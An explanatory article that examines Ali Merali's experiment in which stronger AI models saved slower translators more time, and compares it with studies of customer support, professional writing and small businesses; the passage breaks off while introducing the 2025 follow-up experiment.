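# Ali Merali's finding that lower-skilled translators gain more from stronger AI models

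## The translation experiment and how it measured skill

In 2024 the economist Ali Merali gave professional translators AI language models of different strengths and found that stronger models helped slower translators far more than faster ones. Merali calls the slower half of the translators lower-skilled and the faster half higher-skilled. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model cut working time by 21.1% for the lower-skilled half and 4.9% for the higher-skilled half.

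Merali works in the economics department at Yale University. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, summarize or translate. Economists had already run a number of experiments on how these models affect people's work. Usually, they gave some workers a model and compared them with workers who didn't have one. This design measures the effect of access to the models available at the time, but models change quickly.

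Merali wanted to know how the benefit changes as models improve, which requires comparing people who use a stronger model with people who use a weaker one. The result can differ from that of a comparison between people with and without AI, because a weak model might already save a lot of time and a strong one hardly any more. A series of randomized trials on the question received $54,650 in July 2024 on the recommendation of the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Good Ventures' *Ali Merali — Economics Research on AI Model Scaling Effects*.

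### Why training compute stands for strength

Developers train a language model by running it over a great deal of text and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, and Merali uses it to measure a model's strength.

That may look a bit like judging a cook by the gas bill. The case for it goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, who studied how a model's loss depends on the resources that go into it. Loss is a score for bad prediction. The less probability a model gave to the word that actually came next, the higher its loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with compute along a power law, a curve of the form

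L = a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are positive constants. Multiply C by ten and L shrinks by the same proportion every time, whether the starting point was a small model or a large one. (Take logarithms of both sides and the curve becomes a straight line.) The constant b is small, so the returns diminish: *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the gain from each doubling of model size or training data at only a few percent less loss.

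This is why Merali reports effects per tenfold step in training compute rather than per trillion operations. A step from 10^24 to 10^25 operations takes ten times as many extra operations as a step from 10^23 to 10^24, but the power law predicts the same proportional improvement from both. Training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, according to the research institute Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated November 2026), so a tenfold step takes about 17 months.

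Loss measures the error in a model's predictions, so lower loss doesn't guarantee that anyone will translate faster. The experiment tested whether translators save time when they use models with lower loss.

Training compute is also an incomplete measure of a model's capability. Developers find better training methods and better data, so a newer model can beat an older one trained with the same number of operations. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, a follow-up experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, tried to separate the two effects and attributed 56% of the yearly gain in speed to compute and 44% to better methods. The translation regressions adjust for language and text but not for a model's release date. If the models with more compute were also newer, the regressions attribute some of the effect of better methods to compute. Merali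 (2026), in a post titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, also acknowledges that training compute excludes the computing a model does while it answers, for instance when it reasons at length before replying, and that a growing share of progress comes from this computing.

### What the translators did

Merali recruited 300 translators on Freelancer and Fiverr, two websites where people sell their services by the job. They translated from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translator began by translating one text without AI. Merali's measure of skill comes from this baseline text, so the finding about skill depends on it.

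Five more texts followed, making 1,800 translations in all. For each of these, translators were randomly assigned to work with one of thirteen models or with no AI. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2024), the trial's public registration, Merali describes dividing the translators among the fourteen conditions anew for each text. The numbers fit that description, since 108 of the 1,500 translations after the baseline were unaided, and that count would be a multiple of five if every translator had stayed in one condition throughout. So the same person could work with a weak model on one text and a strong one on the next. The models covered a fairly modest range of strength, with the most training compute being a little over a hundred times the least.

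The texts were single paragraphs from different kinds of writing. Three summarize economics papers, one is a politician's question about a poor harvest in eastern England, and one reads like literary fiction. Another, about 75 words long, concerns college football in Kentucky at a time when coaches made their own endorsement deals, separately from their universities. A new head coach had signed a deal with Pepsi that included sideline rights. A man named Host then brought the state's largest Coca-Cola distributor to a game, and the distributor was confused to see Pepsi cups on the team's bench. Parts of this passage are hard to translate, because "sideline rights" has no obvious equivalent in a country without the sport, and "Host", at the start of a sentence, looks like a common noun.

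Three graders scored the translations on a seven-point scale. Translators received $10, plus $2 for each text that scored 6 or higher. The bonus gave them a reason to do more than paste in the model's output, but mostly when a translation was close to a 6, since raising one from a 3 to a 5 earned nothing extra. Running the models for all of the nearly 1,400 assisted translations cost less than a dollar in total.

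### The average results

Translators took an average of 600.7 seconds per text without AI and 413.8 seconds with it, a saving of 31%. This estimate of the effect of AI access pools weak and strong models. It is imprecise because only 108 translations were done without AI, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 87 to 287 seconds saved.

For the effect of a stronger model, Merali sets the unaided translations aside and fits a line through the remaining 1,392:

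time = α + β · log₁₀(training compute) + adjustments for language and text

A tenfold step raises the logarithm by one, so β is the change in working time per step. The estimate is about −51 seconds, or 12.3% of the average time with AI. The confidence interval is again wide, running from a reduction of about 20 seconds to one of about 82 seconds.

Merali also ran the regression on the logarithm of time. Stronger models still save time in this version, but the saving is about 9% per step rather than the headline 12.3%. Very long times, as when someone leaves a page open over lunch, affect an average of logarithms much less than an average in seconds.

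Each tenfold increase in compute also raised the quality grade by 0.25 points, or 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely grades spread around their average). Access to AI, averaged over all thirteen models, added about as much, 0.24 points, once Merali adjusted for language and text. The models span about two tenfold steps. If each step adds the same amount and the models are spaced fairly evenly, the weakest added next to nothing to quality and the strongest added around half a point. On the same rough reasoning, though, even the weakest models saved a couple of minutes per text.

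Earnings per minute combine speed and quality, since a translator can raise them by finishing sooner or by winning more bonuses. These earnings rose by 16.1% for each tenfold increase in model training compute.

It is unclear how well these averages apply beyond short translations. In a follow-up with consultants, analysts and managers, Merali found that a tenfold increase in training compute cut working time by 6.3%, about half the average reduction for translators. Stronger models did not improve the quality of the work people produced with them.

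### How Merali defined skill

To see who gained most, Merali measured skill by translators' scores on a baseline text. Everyone translated it unaided, so the experiment's models could not have affected those scores.

Merali first describes ranking translators by their baseline earnings per minute, which would reflect quality through the bonus, but actually divides them only by the time they took on that text. Translators who took longer than the median count as lower-skilled, and those who took less count as higher-skilled.

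Merali classifies translators by their speed on the baseline text, which doesn't distinguish slow, careful workers from slow, struggling ones. A translator who took twelve minutes and produced work graded 6 would count as lower-skilled than one who took six minutes and produced work graded 4, though most clients would call the first more skilled. Speed matters to freelancers paid by the job, so the measure isn't arbitrary, but it isn't what most people mean by skill in translation, and "lower-skilled" here doesn't mean "translates badly".

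A single paragraph is also little evidence for classifying a translator's skill. Someone who answered the phone during the baseline text may have been placed in the lower-skilled half for that reason. The labels are relative to the sample, so even in a group of excellent translators, the slower half would be labeled lower-skilled.

Language may complicate the split further. On the later texts, with AI, translators into Hindi were typically much faster than translators into Spanish. Their times are about 43% lower in the regression on logarithms, but the averages in seconds hardly differ, which suggests many quick translations and some very slow ones. If the baseline times followed the same pattern, a single median for all three languages would put a large share of the Hindi translators in the higher-skilled group, and the two groups would differ in language as well as speed.

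With the groups in place, testing for a difference between them takes one addition to the regression. Let S equal 1 for a lower-skilled translator and 0 for a higher-skilled one:

time = α + β · log₁₀(compute) + γ · S + δ · S · log₁₀(compute)

Here β is the effect of a tenfold step on higher-skilled translators, and β + δ is its effect on lower-skilled ones. The coefficient γ accounts for lower-skilled translators being slower to begin with. The interaction term, δ, is the difference between the two effects. If it were zero, both groups would save the same number of seconds per step.

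Merali had planned to look for such a difference. The registration, which Merali first filed on July 9, 2024 and last updated on July 18, four days before the planned start, lists three primary outcomes: productivity by compute (labeled "Main"), the interaction between a translator's baseline ability and compute ("Main 2"), and the difficulty of the task, measured by language. Planning the comparison in advance counts in the finding's favor, because a researcher who tries enough subgroups after the fact will eventually find one that stands out by luck.

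However, the public entry doesn't define "baseline ability". It refers readers to an analysis plan that isn't public for the definitions and the exact regressions. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Merali had chosen time, rather than grades or earnings per minute, before seeing the data, or whether the split at the median was planned. This matters because Merali switched from earnings per minute to time. The registration does show that Merali meant to ask whether skill matters.

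## The fourfold difference and what it measures

Merali's regression estimates how many seconds translators save per text with each tenfold increase in training compute. After adjusting for language and text, Merali puts β, the effect on higher-skilled translators, at −20.8 seconds and δ, the additional effect on lower-skilled translators, at −69.4. So each tenfold increase saved the faster half of the translators about 21 seconds per text and the slower half about 90.

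Merali converts these savings into 4.9% for higher-skilled translators and 21.1% for lower-skilled ones per tenfold increase in compute, a ratio of a little over four. The p-value for the difference is 0.017, which means that if stronger models helped both groups equally, a difference at least this large would appear in about 1.7% of such experiments. Merali also gives the savings per "GPT-jump", the roughly 70-fold increase in compute between one numbered GPT model and the next. That is about 1.85 tenfold steps, so the savings become 9% and 39%.

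The fourfold figure applies only to time. It's easy to assume that it also applies to grades and earnings, because the paper's abstract gives it right after the average gains in all three.

### Percentages of a shared average

A 21% reduction sounds as though a slower translator who used to need ten minutes now needs just under eight. But Merali didn't divide each group's saving by that group's own time. Both percentages come out right only if the savings are divided by about 427 seconds, which is the average for all 1,500 texts after the baseline, with both groups together and the unaided translations included. (The headline 12.3% is a share of the average for assisted texts alone, but the choice between these two averages hardly matters.)

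The shared average matters a great deal, however, because the two groups work at very different speeds. Merali doesn't report their average times, but they follow from a version of the regression without the adjustments for language and text:

time = 796.7 + 2,015.4 · S − 22.7 · log₁₀(compute) − 66.5 · S · log₁₀(compute)

As before, S is 1 for a lower-skilled translator and 0 for a higher-skilled one. The 2,015 seconds is the gap the equation gives for a model trained with a single operation, where the logarithm is zero. For any real model, the last term cancels most of this gap.

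Base 10 is an inference, since the table gives the variable only as the log of compute, but the average time supports it. With half the translators in each group, the equation produces the observed average for assisted texts, 413.8 seconds, when the logarithm is about 24.8. In base 10, this means a model trained with 10^24.8 operations, which is plausible for 2024. With natural logarithms, it would mean about 60 billion operations, which a laptop can perform in about a second.

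For this average model, the equation gives 233 seconds per text for higher-skilled translators and about 600 for lower-skilled ones. These times, and the figures below based on them, are calculated from the published coefficients and are not reported by Merali. A tenfold step saves higher-skilled translators 22.7 seconds, or 10% of their time, and lower-skilled translators 89.2 seconds, or 15% of theirs. As a percentage, the lower-skilled group's saving is about 1.5 times as large.

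The fourfold difference comes mostly from the difference in starting times. Lower-skilled translators initially took 2.6 times as long per text as higher-skilled ones and saved a share of that time 1.5 times as large, and 2.6 times 1.5 is about 3.9. If stronger models had cut everyone's time by the same percentage, Merali's method would still have shown the slower group gaining 2.6 times as much.

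This problem is common in comparisons between groups. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, gives the example of a treatment that raises one group's outcome from 5 to 10 and another's from 15 to 20. Both groups gain 5, but the first doubles its outcome while the second improves by a third, so the treatment works equally well for both if you subtract and better for the first if you divide. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if the treatment and the trait that separates the groups both affect the outcome, the effect has to differ between the groups on at least one of these scales. Since some people translate faster than others and stronger models save time, some difference was almost bound to appear in seconds or in percentages.

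Neither scale is wrong. Someone who wants to know how many working minutes a better model frees up should count seconds, and by that measure the slower group really does gain about four times as much. Merali's own short version from 2026, that lower-skilled translators saw "4x larger time reductions", is accurate in this sense. Someone who wants to know whether slower translators are catching up should also look at their times relative to those of faster translators. The same equation gives these times for models one tenfold step apart:

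| Training compute | Higher-skilled | Lower-skilled | Gap | Lower-skilled time ÷ higher-skilled time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 251 s | 670 s | 419 s | 2.67 |
| 10^25 operations | 229 s | 581 s | 352 s | 2.54 |

Skill compression is a narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger workers on the same task. Its size here depends on how the gap is measured. In seconds, the gap shrinks substantially, by 16%. In relative terms, it shrinks much less. The slower group takes 2.67 times as long as the faster group with the weaker model and 2.54 times as long with the stronger one. In texts finished per hour, the gap widens slightly.

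The figures per GPT-jump change in the same way. A 70-fold increase from 10^24 operations saves lower-skilled translators about 25% of their own time and higher-skilled translators about 17%, compared with Merali's 39% and 9%.

A GPT-jump also covers nearly the whole range of models in the experiment, which is just over two tenfold steps, so the data can't show what happens after another jump. The straight lines can't continue forever. If they did, the two groups would take the same time, about 108 seconds, with a model trained on 10^30.3 operations, and beyond that the translators who were slower would become faster. Merali's forecast of productivity growth assumes that models close to that point, trained on around 10^30 operations, will be on sale by 2030.

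### How precise the comparison is

The saving for lower-skilled translators is fairly certain. Its 95% confidence interval, which assumes the two groups are independent samples, runs from about 50 to 131 seconds per tenfold step. For higher-skilled translators, the standard error (20.4 seconds) is almost as large as the estimate (20.8 seconds), so a tenfold step may have saved them up to a minute per text or slowed them by as much as 19 seconds.

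This makes the ratio of four very imprecise, because a fraction might be enormous if its denominator might be close to zero. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains how to calculate confidence limits for such a fraction, and shows that they are unbounded whenever the denominator isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Applied to Merali's coefficients, again with the groups treated as independent, this method gives a 95% range that starts at about 1.2 and has no upper limit. (The range also includes cases where stronger models slow higher-skilled translators down, which would make a ratio of savings much less meaningful.) The data are compatible with lower-skilled translators saving slightly more seconds than higher-skilled ones, or forty times as many.

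The difference in the percentage of their own time that each group saved is even less certain. The gap between 10% and 15% has a standard error of nine or ten percentage points, by a rough calculation that treats the groups' average times as known. So the experiment gives decent evidence that slower translators saved more seconds, but hardly any that they saved a larger share of their time.

Differences between groups are generally hard to estimate. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman explains that in a balanced experiment, an interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect. The average effect is estimated from the whole sample, while the interaction is the difference between two estimates, each from half the sample. Merali's results closely match this ratio: the standard error is 29.1 seconds for the interaction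 term and 15.7 seconds for the average effect.

Gelman also warns that when a study has little chance of detecting an effect, only an unusually large estimate can reach statistical significance, so significant estimates tend to be too high. Suppose the true difference between Merali's groups were about 25 seconds, or half the average saving, the proportion Gelman treats as a reasonable default. An experiment with Merali's standard error would then find a significant difference only about one time in seven, and those estimates would average about 72 seconds, close to Merali's 69.

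That doesn't show that the true difference is 25 seconds. A true difference close to 69 seconds would fit the data better, and Gelman accepts that some interactions are large. But anyone who expects most interactions to be modest should suspect that Merali's estimate is too high. Merali planned the comparison in advance, but that doesn't guard against this kind of exaggeration. It's also unclear how large a difference Merali designed the experiment to detect, because the public version of the registration leaves the field for the smallest detectable effect blank.

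The 1,392 assisted translations probably aren't all independent observations, because they come from at most 300 people, and someone who is slow on one text is likely to be slow on the next. Economists often allow for this by clustering standard errors, which here would mean treating each translator's texts as a group of related observations. Merali doesn't mention clustering in the tables.

According to *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017), whether that is a mistake depends on the study's design. The paper recommends clustering if researchers assign the treatment to whole groups at once, or if they sample only some groups from a larger population. Merali seems to have randomly assigned a model to each translator separately for every text, so the assignment gives little reason to cluster. The sampling does give a reason, at least for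 conclusions about translators in general, since the experiment includes only a few of them. Clustering might barely change the result, but a standard error about a fifth larger would push the p-value for the difference above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Merali also doesn't mention robust standard errors in the tables. These allow for some observations being more scattered than others, and Merali did use them in several tables of the later paper on consultants, data analysts and managers. Slower translators' times are probably more scattered than faster translators' times. If so, the ordinary formula overstates the precision of the slower group's estimate and understates that of the faster group's. These errors roughly cancel when comparing two equally large groups, so they matter less for the p-value of 0.017 than for the claim that the faster group's saving could be zero.

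### What speed stands for

Merali assigned the models at random, so within each half of the sample, people with strong models should resemble people with weak ones. This supports attributing each group's saving to the model it used.

The experiment doesn't show that being slow causes a translator to gain more. Merali randomized the models, not the translators' speed, and speed may be correlated with other factors that affect the gain. Bulbulia stresses that finding different effects between groups doesn't show what would happen if people moved from one group to the other.

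For example, one translator might check every sentence against the original and rewrite whatever sounds wrong, while another reads the draft once and submits it. The first is slow without AI and saves a lot of time when a better model leaves less to fix. The second saves little, because reading the draft takes about as long either way. The slower translator would then gain more because of the extra care. Alternatively, the slower translators may have struggled with the English, and stronger models may have solved the hard parts for them.

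Language is another possible explanation, but the published regressions offer some evidence against it. Adjusting for language and text moves the interaction term only from −66.5 to −69.4 seconds, so the interaction doesn't arise just because translators into one language are faster on average. However, the adjustment doesn't account for stronger models helping more in one language than in another, which could still explain part of the difference.

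Speed on one paragraph evidently predicts speed on the next five. Training compute alone explains less than 1% of the variation in working times, but adding the skill split and its interaction with compute raises this to nearly 15%. Any translators misclassified by that single paragraph probably reduce the measured difference between the groups, so the difference between consistently slow and consistently fast translators could be larger than the one Merali found.

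The finding doesn't cover very poor translators, because Merali required at least a year of professional experience and excluded the later results of anyone whose baseline translation fell below a quality threshold.

### Results without a skill split

Merali has published the skill split only for time in seconds. A regression on the logarithm of time, like the one Merali ran for all translators together, would come closer to showing each group's saving as a share of its own time, so readers wouldn't need to reconstruct it from coefficients. It would also give less weight to extremely long times, which could matter here. Even after accounting for compute, individual times typically differ from the fitted line by almost 500 seconds, which is longer than the average assisted text took. A few slower translators who took a break while working with a weak model could have produced a good part of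 the 69 seconds.

Merali also doesn't report grades separately by skill level, so it is unclear whether slower translators' work improved too or they saved time by checking less. Earnings per minute, which Merali describes as the registered plan's preferred measure of productivity, isn't broken down by skill level either.

In May 2025, Merali registered a later experiment with managers, consultants, data analysts, solicitors and software engineers, and planned to compare its effects on log time, hourly earnings and grades by ability. The results tables in the December 2025 paper on consultants, data analysts and managers don't include this comparison. A difference by ability would have been hard to detect, since even the average effect of a tenfold step on working time had a p-value of about 0.31 in those tables.

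The effect of access to AI for each group of translators is also missing. If the 108 unaided texts divide evenly, there would be only about 54 per group from which to estimate it. Slower translators may have gained a lot from even the weakest model, or they may have needed a strong one to gain much. A larger effect of a stronger model on slower translators is consistent with either possibility.

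## Comparison with the studies of customer support and professional writing

Two earlier studies, one of customer support and one of professional writing, measured how much weaker and stronger workers gained from access to AI. Both found that weaker workers gained most, but they measured skill differently and suggest different reasons for the result.

### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024; first circulated in 2023) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Most agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small business owners in the United States. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of the agents an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

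Apart from a small pilot, the company didn't hand out access at random. But only two trainers ran the introductory sessions, so agents on the same team started at different times. This allowed the economists to compare agents who had the assistant with agents who were still waiting for it or never got it:

issues resolved per hour = agent effect + month effect + experience effect + β · AI

Here AI equals 1 once an agent has access and 0 before. The agent effect removes lasting differences between people, and the month effect removes changes that affect everyone at once, such as tax season. β measures the change in an agent's output after getting the assistant, compared with the change among agents without it over the same months. The estimate was 0.30 issues per hour, or 15% of the earlier average of 1.97. Managers chose who started first, which could have inflated the estimate if they favored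 strong agents. The gain was larger when the economists relied instead on the date the assistant first reached each agent's team.

"Generative AI at Work", the customer support study, measured agents' skill before the AI assistant was introduced. Each month, it ranked agents against others at the same employer on speed, the share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction. It averaged the three rankings, then averaged the results over three months. This is a much broader measure than the time someone takes over one paragraph. A slow agent who solved nearly every problem and left customers happy could still rank well.

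Less-skilled customer support agents resolved about 30% more issues per hour with the AI assistant, and the bottom fifth gained 36%. The top fifth saw no significant change in issues resolved per hour, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Because the best agents gained so little, the productivity gap between them and less-skilled agents narrowed in both absolute and relative terms. In Merali's study, lower-skilled translators saved four times as much time from stronger models as higher-skilled translators did, but only about 1.5 times as much when each group's saving is measured as a share of its own time.

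Sorting people by past results can mislead, because some of the bottom fifth will have had a bad few months and would have recovered anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by plotting output for the bottom, middle and top thirds. Output rose in all three groups, whereas the top third's should have fallen if agents were only returning to their usual level. Merali's comparison of weak and strong models largely avoids this problem. Every assisted text came after the baseline, so any return to usual performance affects translators with either kind of model alike.

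The weaker agents may have gained more because the assistant's suggestions could pass on the habits of strong agents. Its developer had trained it on past conversations and given extra weight to those of top performers. The suggestions therefore give novices new ideas but mostly show top agents what top agents already do.

The chats offer some support for this. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the messages of high- and low-skill agents was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 among agents who had it. The increase is larger than it looks, because even a high-skill agent's own messages from before and after the assistant arrived had a similarity of only 0.67. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, since a change in what customers ask about would also change what agents write.

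Data from software outages also suggest that some agents learned from the assistant rather than only copying its suggestions. When it crashed, agents still finished chats roughly 15% to 25% faster than before they first used it. The gain was small when an outage came a month after an agent got access and larger after three months. It appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. Outages were rare, so these estimates are noisy, and they cover only the length of chats, not whether the agent solved the problem.

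### Professional writing

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports a randomized experiment with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each completed two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and learned that they could use it for the second. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had to create an account. Experienced professionals who didn't know who had used ChatGPT graded the work from 1 to 7.

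Skill here means the grade on the first task, which everyone wrote before the experiment offered ChatGPT. In the group without it, people who did well the first time tended to do well again, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two grades. In the group with ChatGPT, the correlation was only 0.14. (Noy and Zhang call these correlations, but their graph shows them as slopes: an extra point on the first task predicted 0.41 extra points on the second without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it.)

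With ChatGPT, weak writers' grades rose by 1 to 2 points, while strong writers' grades stayed the same. Both groups saved about ten minutes on a task that took an average of 27 minutes without it.

ChatGPT mostly replaced these writers' own effort, and they don't seem to have picked up better habits from it. A third of the group with ChatGPT reported submitting its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they had edited the text, but most of them spent two minutes or less on it after pasting it in. Longer editing didn't lead to higher grades, and ChatGPT users scored no better on average than the raw ChatGPT output that Noy and Zhang gave to the graders. If nearly everyone submits text written by ChatGPT, their grades will be similar however well each person writes.

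That mechanism probably explains less of what happened in Merali's experiment. Translators with AI still spent almost seven minutes on a paragraph, and the slower half spent about ten. A model drafts a paragraph in seconds, so unless the translators took breaks, they must have spent much of this time reading, checking and rewriting.

### Comparing the three results

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Noy and Zhang | Merali |
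|---|---|---|---|
| Skill measure | Speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction over three months | Grade on a first task | Time on one unaided text |
| AI contrast | GPT-3 assistant or none | ChatGPT or none | A tenfold step in training compute |
| Outcome | Issues resolved per hour | Grade and time on a second task | Seconds per text |
| Lower-skilled | About 30% more | 1 to 2 points higher; about 10 minutes saved | About 90 seconds saved |
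| Higher-skilled | No significant change; slightly lower quality | Same grade; about 10 minutes saved | About 21 seconds saved |

The first two studies in the table measure the effect of access to AI, while Merali measures the effect of a stronger model, so the three studies don't confirm a single result.

Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, show how these two effects can point in opposite directions. In their model, a job consists of several tasks, and workers hand a task to the technology only if it does that task better than they do. Suppose translating consists of drafting and checking, and a translator's output is the square root of drafting skill times checking skill. A weaker translator has skills of 1 and 2.25, and a stronger one has skills of 4 and 9. These numbers are only an illustration, but they fit the model's assumptions:

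| | Weaker translator's output | Stronger translator's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| AI that drafts at level 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| AI that drafts at level 16 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

If an AI drafts no better than the stronger of two translators, only the weaker translator benefits, and the gap between them shrinks. If a second AI drafts better than both, both will use it, but the stronger translator may gain more from the improvement by checking its drafts better. In that case, researchers testing access to the first AI would find that it narrows the gap, but if they compared the two AIs, they would find that the stronger one widens it.

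Benzell and Myers measure inequality as the difference in output. By that measure, Merali's translators look a bit like the last step in this example, since the gap in texts finished per hour widened slightly with stronger models. The estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence of widening, but they don't show the narrowing that readers of the earlier studies might expect.

Neither earlier study compares weaker models with stronger ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closest, because agents who got the assistant later used a more recently updated version. Their gains in the first month were similar to those of earlier users. However, these were updates to one product built on GPT-3, whereas Merali tested thirteen models.

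Noy and Zhang found that AI narrowed the gap between good and bad writers in quality but not in time, because both groups saved the same ten minutes. Merali reports a narrower gap only in time. These findings are compatible because Noy and Zhang sorted people by grade and Merali sorted them by speed. Had Noy and Zhang sorted writers by speed, the slower ones would very likely have saved more minutes, if only because someone who needs fifteen minutes for a task can't save twenty. If Merali had sorted translators by the grade on their baseline text, the difference in time savings might have disappeared.

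Merali cites the customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues only for its average effect, which goes into a forecast of productivity growth, and doesn't present the fourfold figure as a replication of the study's finding about skill. For the idea that AI helps the least skilled most, Merali refers only in general terms to experiments on professional tasks and legal work. The average Merali cites is 14%, from the 2023 version of *Generative AI at Work*. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024) give the same figure in *The Economics of Generative AI*, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) put it at 15% in the final article.

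### When stronger performers gain more

Access to AI doesn't always help weaker performers most. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half received an assistant based on GPT-4 over WhatsApp, and the other half received ordinary business guides. The researchers tracked revenues and profits through surveys.

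On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But businesses that were below the median before the experiment lost about 8%, while those above it gained about 15%. The evidence is stronger for the loss (p = 0.007) than for the gain (p = 0.07). The abstract of the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, also states the loss more firmly than the gain. It says that low performers did nearly 10% worse and that high performers "may have benefited by over 15%".

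Otis and colleagues found no evidence that the more successful owners asked better questions. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics and got similar advice. An algorithm given only the questions did no better than chance at predicting whether an owner was a high or low performer.

The difference seems to lie in which advice the owners followed. The assistant usually answered with three to five suggestions, so owners with access to it received about two dozen on average during the experiment. Among low performers, the assistant raised the share who reported cutting prices or paying for advertising by about 12 percentage points, from 39% in the control group. A discount loses money if it doesn't bring in enough new customers. High performers more often described changes that fit their own business. One started renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and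 another found a way to get power during blackouts.

This suggests why open-ended work may favor stronger performers. A support agent sees a suggested reply to the problem at hand, and the system offers nothing when it has too little training data on the topic. A business owner can ask about anything and has to choose from a mixture of good and bad ideas. Otis and colleagues illustrate this in their online appendix with a range of suggestions, some of which would raise profits and others lower them. An owner's judgment matters more when that range is wider. "You need expertise as a complement to AI access," David Holtz, one of the researchers, says in an article from Columbia Business School.

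The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself. Otis and colleagues analyzed the messages and survey answers only after seeing the surprising result, and describe the analysis as exploratory. Past profits are also a rough measure of judgment. Owners of more successful businesses may have had more money to carry out the better ideas.

Translating a paragraph is closer to customer support than to running a business, because the translator gets one draft of a fixed text rather than several plans to choose from. But noticing a bad draft still takes judgment. A translator who misses that a model has turned the surname "Host" into a common noun will finish sooner, and this would appear as a gain in Merali's results by skill group, which cover only time.

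### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Benzell and Myers list ten recent studies of generative AI and similar tools that compare weaker and stronger workers. Seven found that the technology narrowed the gap between them, including studies of legal work, consulting and coding. Three found that it widened the gap: the Kenyan experiment and studies of investment analysis and competitive debating.

Most such studies compare people within one occupation, where employers have already screened out many of the weakest candidates. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, studied a wider range of people. In late 2025 they asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem from several documents and reply to their boss by email. Only some had access to an assistant based on GPT-4.1. More educated participants outscored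 less educated ones by 0.548 standard deviations without the assistant and by 0.139, about a quarter as much, with it.

Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked everyone about the same problem. Less educated participants who had used it scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, a small part of the original gain of 1.242. As in the outages at the software company, the people who retained the most seem to have been those who engaged with the work. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the email whether or not they put in much effort themselves, but only those who put in effort did substantially better afterward.

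The result closest to the customer support study comes from the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave some of its support agents an assistant that diagnosed the customer's issue and proposed a solution at the start of each chat. Agents with low customer ratings before the experiment improved most in both speed and ratings. The top fifth got worse ratings than before, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slight declines in quality among the best agents, but their study did not assign the AI assistant randomly. The Alibaba experiment therefore makes it more likely that such declines are real.

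The two teams explain the decline differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that top agents get distracted by the suggestions or accept an adequate one instead of writing a better answer. Ni and colleagues doubt that their top agents relied too heavily on the assistant, because these agents used and trusted it less than others did. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once. When top performers used the assistant, they spent more time away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages, which suggests that the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well.

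Skill at the job may also matter less than skill at using AI. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject on their own with either a language model or traditional materials. The ability to get useful answers from the model and to filter and check them predicted who gained from using it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were good at working with the model this way gained a lot, and people who were bad at it gained little or even did worse.

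Merali's split by unaided speed can't show whether something similar happened among the translators. But they rated their own ability to use AI translation tools at 4.18 out of 5 on average, and they practiced with each model before using it on a text that counted. If those ratings are accurate, few were beginners with AI, and a less practiced group might have gained less from the same models.

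## Whether stronger models will narrow gaps in pay and employment

Merali writes that the difference in gains between lower- and higher-skilled translators has "potentially significant implications" for whether future AI will be skill-biased, and for wage inequality. A technology is skill-biased if it raises demand for skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. A technology with the opposite effect could narrow the pay gap between them. Merali reports the result under the heading "Scaling Laws for Skill-Based Wage Inequality", but the outcome in that regression is time in seconds, and the paper has no data on wages in the translation market.

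A narrower gap in translation time will narrow the gap in pay only if clients keep paying the same for a text and keep hiring slower translators. The pattern would also have to hold for other work and newer models, which Merali's next experiment could have tested.

### The 2025 experiment

Merali recruited the consultants, data analysts and managers mostly through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for studies, and screened out about 90% of applicants. Their tasks took 26 minutes on average. In one, a manager had to correct an analyst's error-filled report on whether a textile firm should expand to Greece. Participants worked with one of thirteen models or without AI. They earned $15 per task, or $30 if graders scored their work at least 5 out of 7.

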